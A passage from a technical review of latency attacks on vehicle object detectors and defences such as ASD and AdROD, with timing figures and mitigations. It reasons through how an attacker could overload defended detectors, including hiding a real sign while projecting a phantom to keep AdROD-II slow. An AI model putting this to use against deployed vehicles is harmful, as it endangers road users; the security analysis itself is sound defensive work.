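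Changing the detector may be a better solution. With compiled code on the Orin NX, the Overload attack slowed a small YOLOv5 from 19.2 to 87.7 ms, but it slowed a small YOLOv8 with no special training only from 18.2 to 21.7 ms. One likely reason is that YOLOv8 predicts one box per position, while YOLOv5 predicts three. For a 640 × 640 image, YOLOv8 therefore produces at most 8,400 boxes instead of 25,200, which cuts the maximum number of pairs of boxes by a factor of nine. The attack still destroyed most of the undefended YOLOv8's accuracy.

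Detectors without NMS avoid this bottleneck. In preliminary tests by Wang and colleagues, the running time of DETR and RT-DETR hardly changed between 0 and 100 objects. However, *TrackFlood* describes an attack that makes such detectors output many phantom objects and overloads the tracker that has to follow them, so the vehicle gains little from the detector's speed.

### Latency attacks on a defended detector

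Running and merging many passes could make a latency attack worse. This is inferred from how the defences work, because the published tests of ASD and AdROD don't include latency attacks. If a developer put full ASD in front of the YOLOv5 on the Jetson NX, and the phantoms survived in all four copies, the four passes would take about 0.9 seconds, compared with 66 ms for an ordinary image. This estimate uses the median attacked image, which took 217.8 ms for one pass. Faint noise might well survive, because ASD's mask usually misses it and one copy is not cleaned. Adversarial training on noise would probably stop some of the phantoms.

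If the program runs NMS on each copy before merging the boxes, the delay grows roughly in proportion to the number of copies. But if it pools all the boxes first, four copies give four times as many boxes and 16 times as many pairs to compare. AdROD-I pools the boxes from its ten generated detectors before running NMS, but it first drops most of the low-confidence boxes. An attacker would also have to create phantoms that fool detectors with unknown weights, which should be about as hard as hiding an object from them.

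False alarms could also keep an on-demand defence in its slow mode. AdROD-II stops attempting recovery if it can't recover any missing object for a sustained period, which limits the delay a single phantom can cause. But if an attacker hides a real sign and also makes a phantom appear briefly, perhaps with a projector, AdROD-II keeps recovering the sign and so doesn't trigger that cutoff. Because it can't recover the phantom, it would run all ten detectors on every frame, taking about 197 ms per frame on the Jetson, for as long as the phantom stays on the watch list.

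Wu and colleagues did not test this attack, and it might fail if the program removes old entries from the list. A developer could guard against it by allowing at most four generated detectors per frame. This would limit latency to about 88 ms when the scene contains few boxes, but the sign would stay hidden in any frame where all four detectors miss it.
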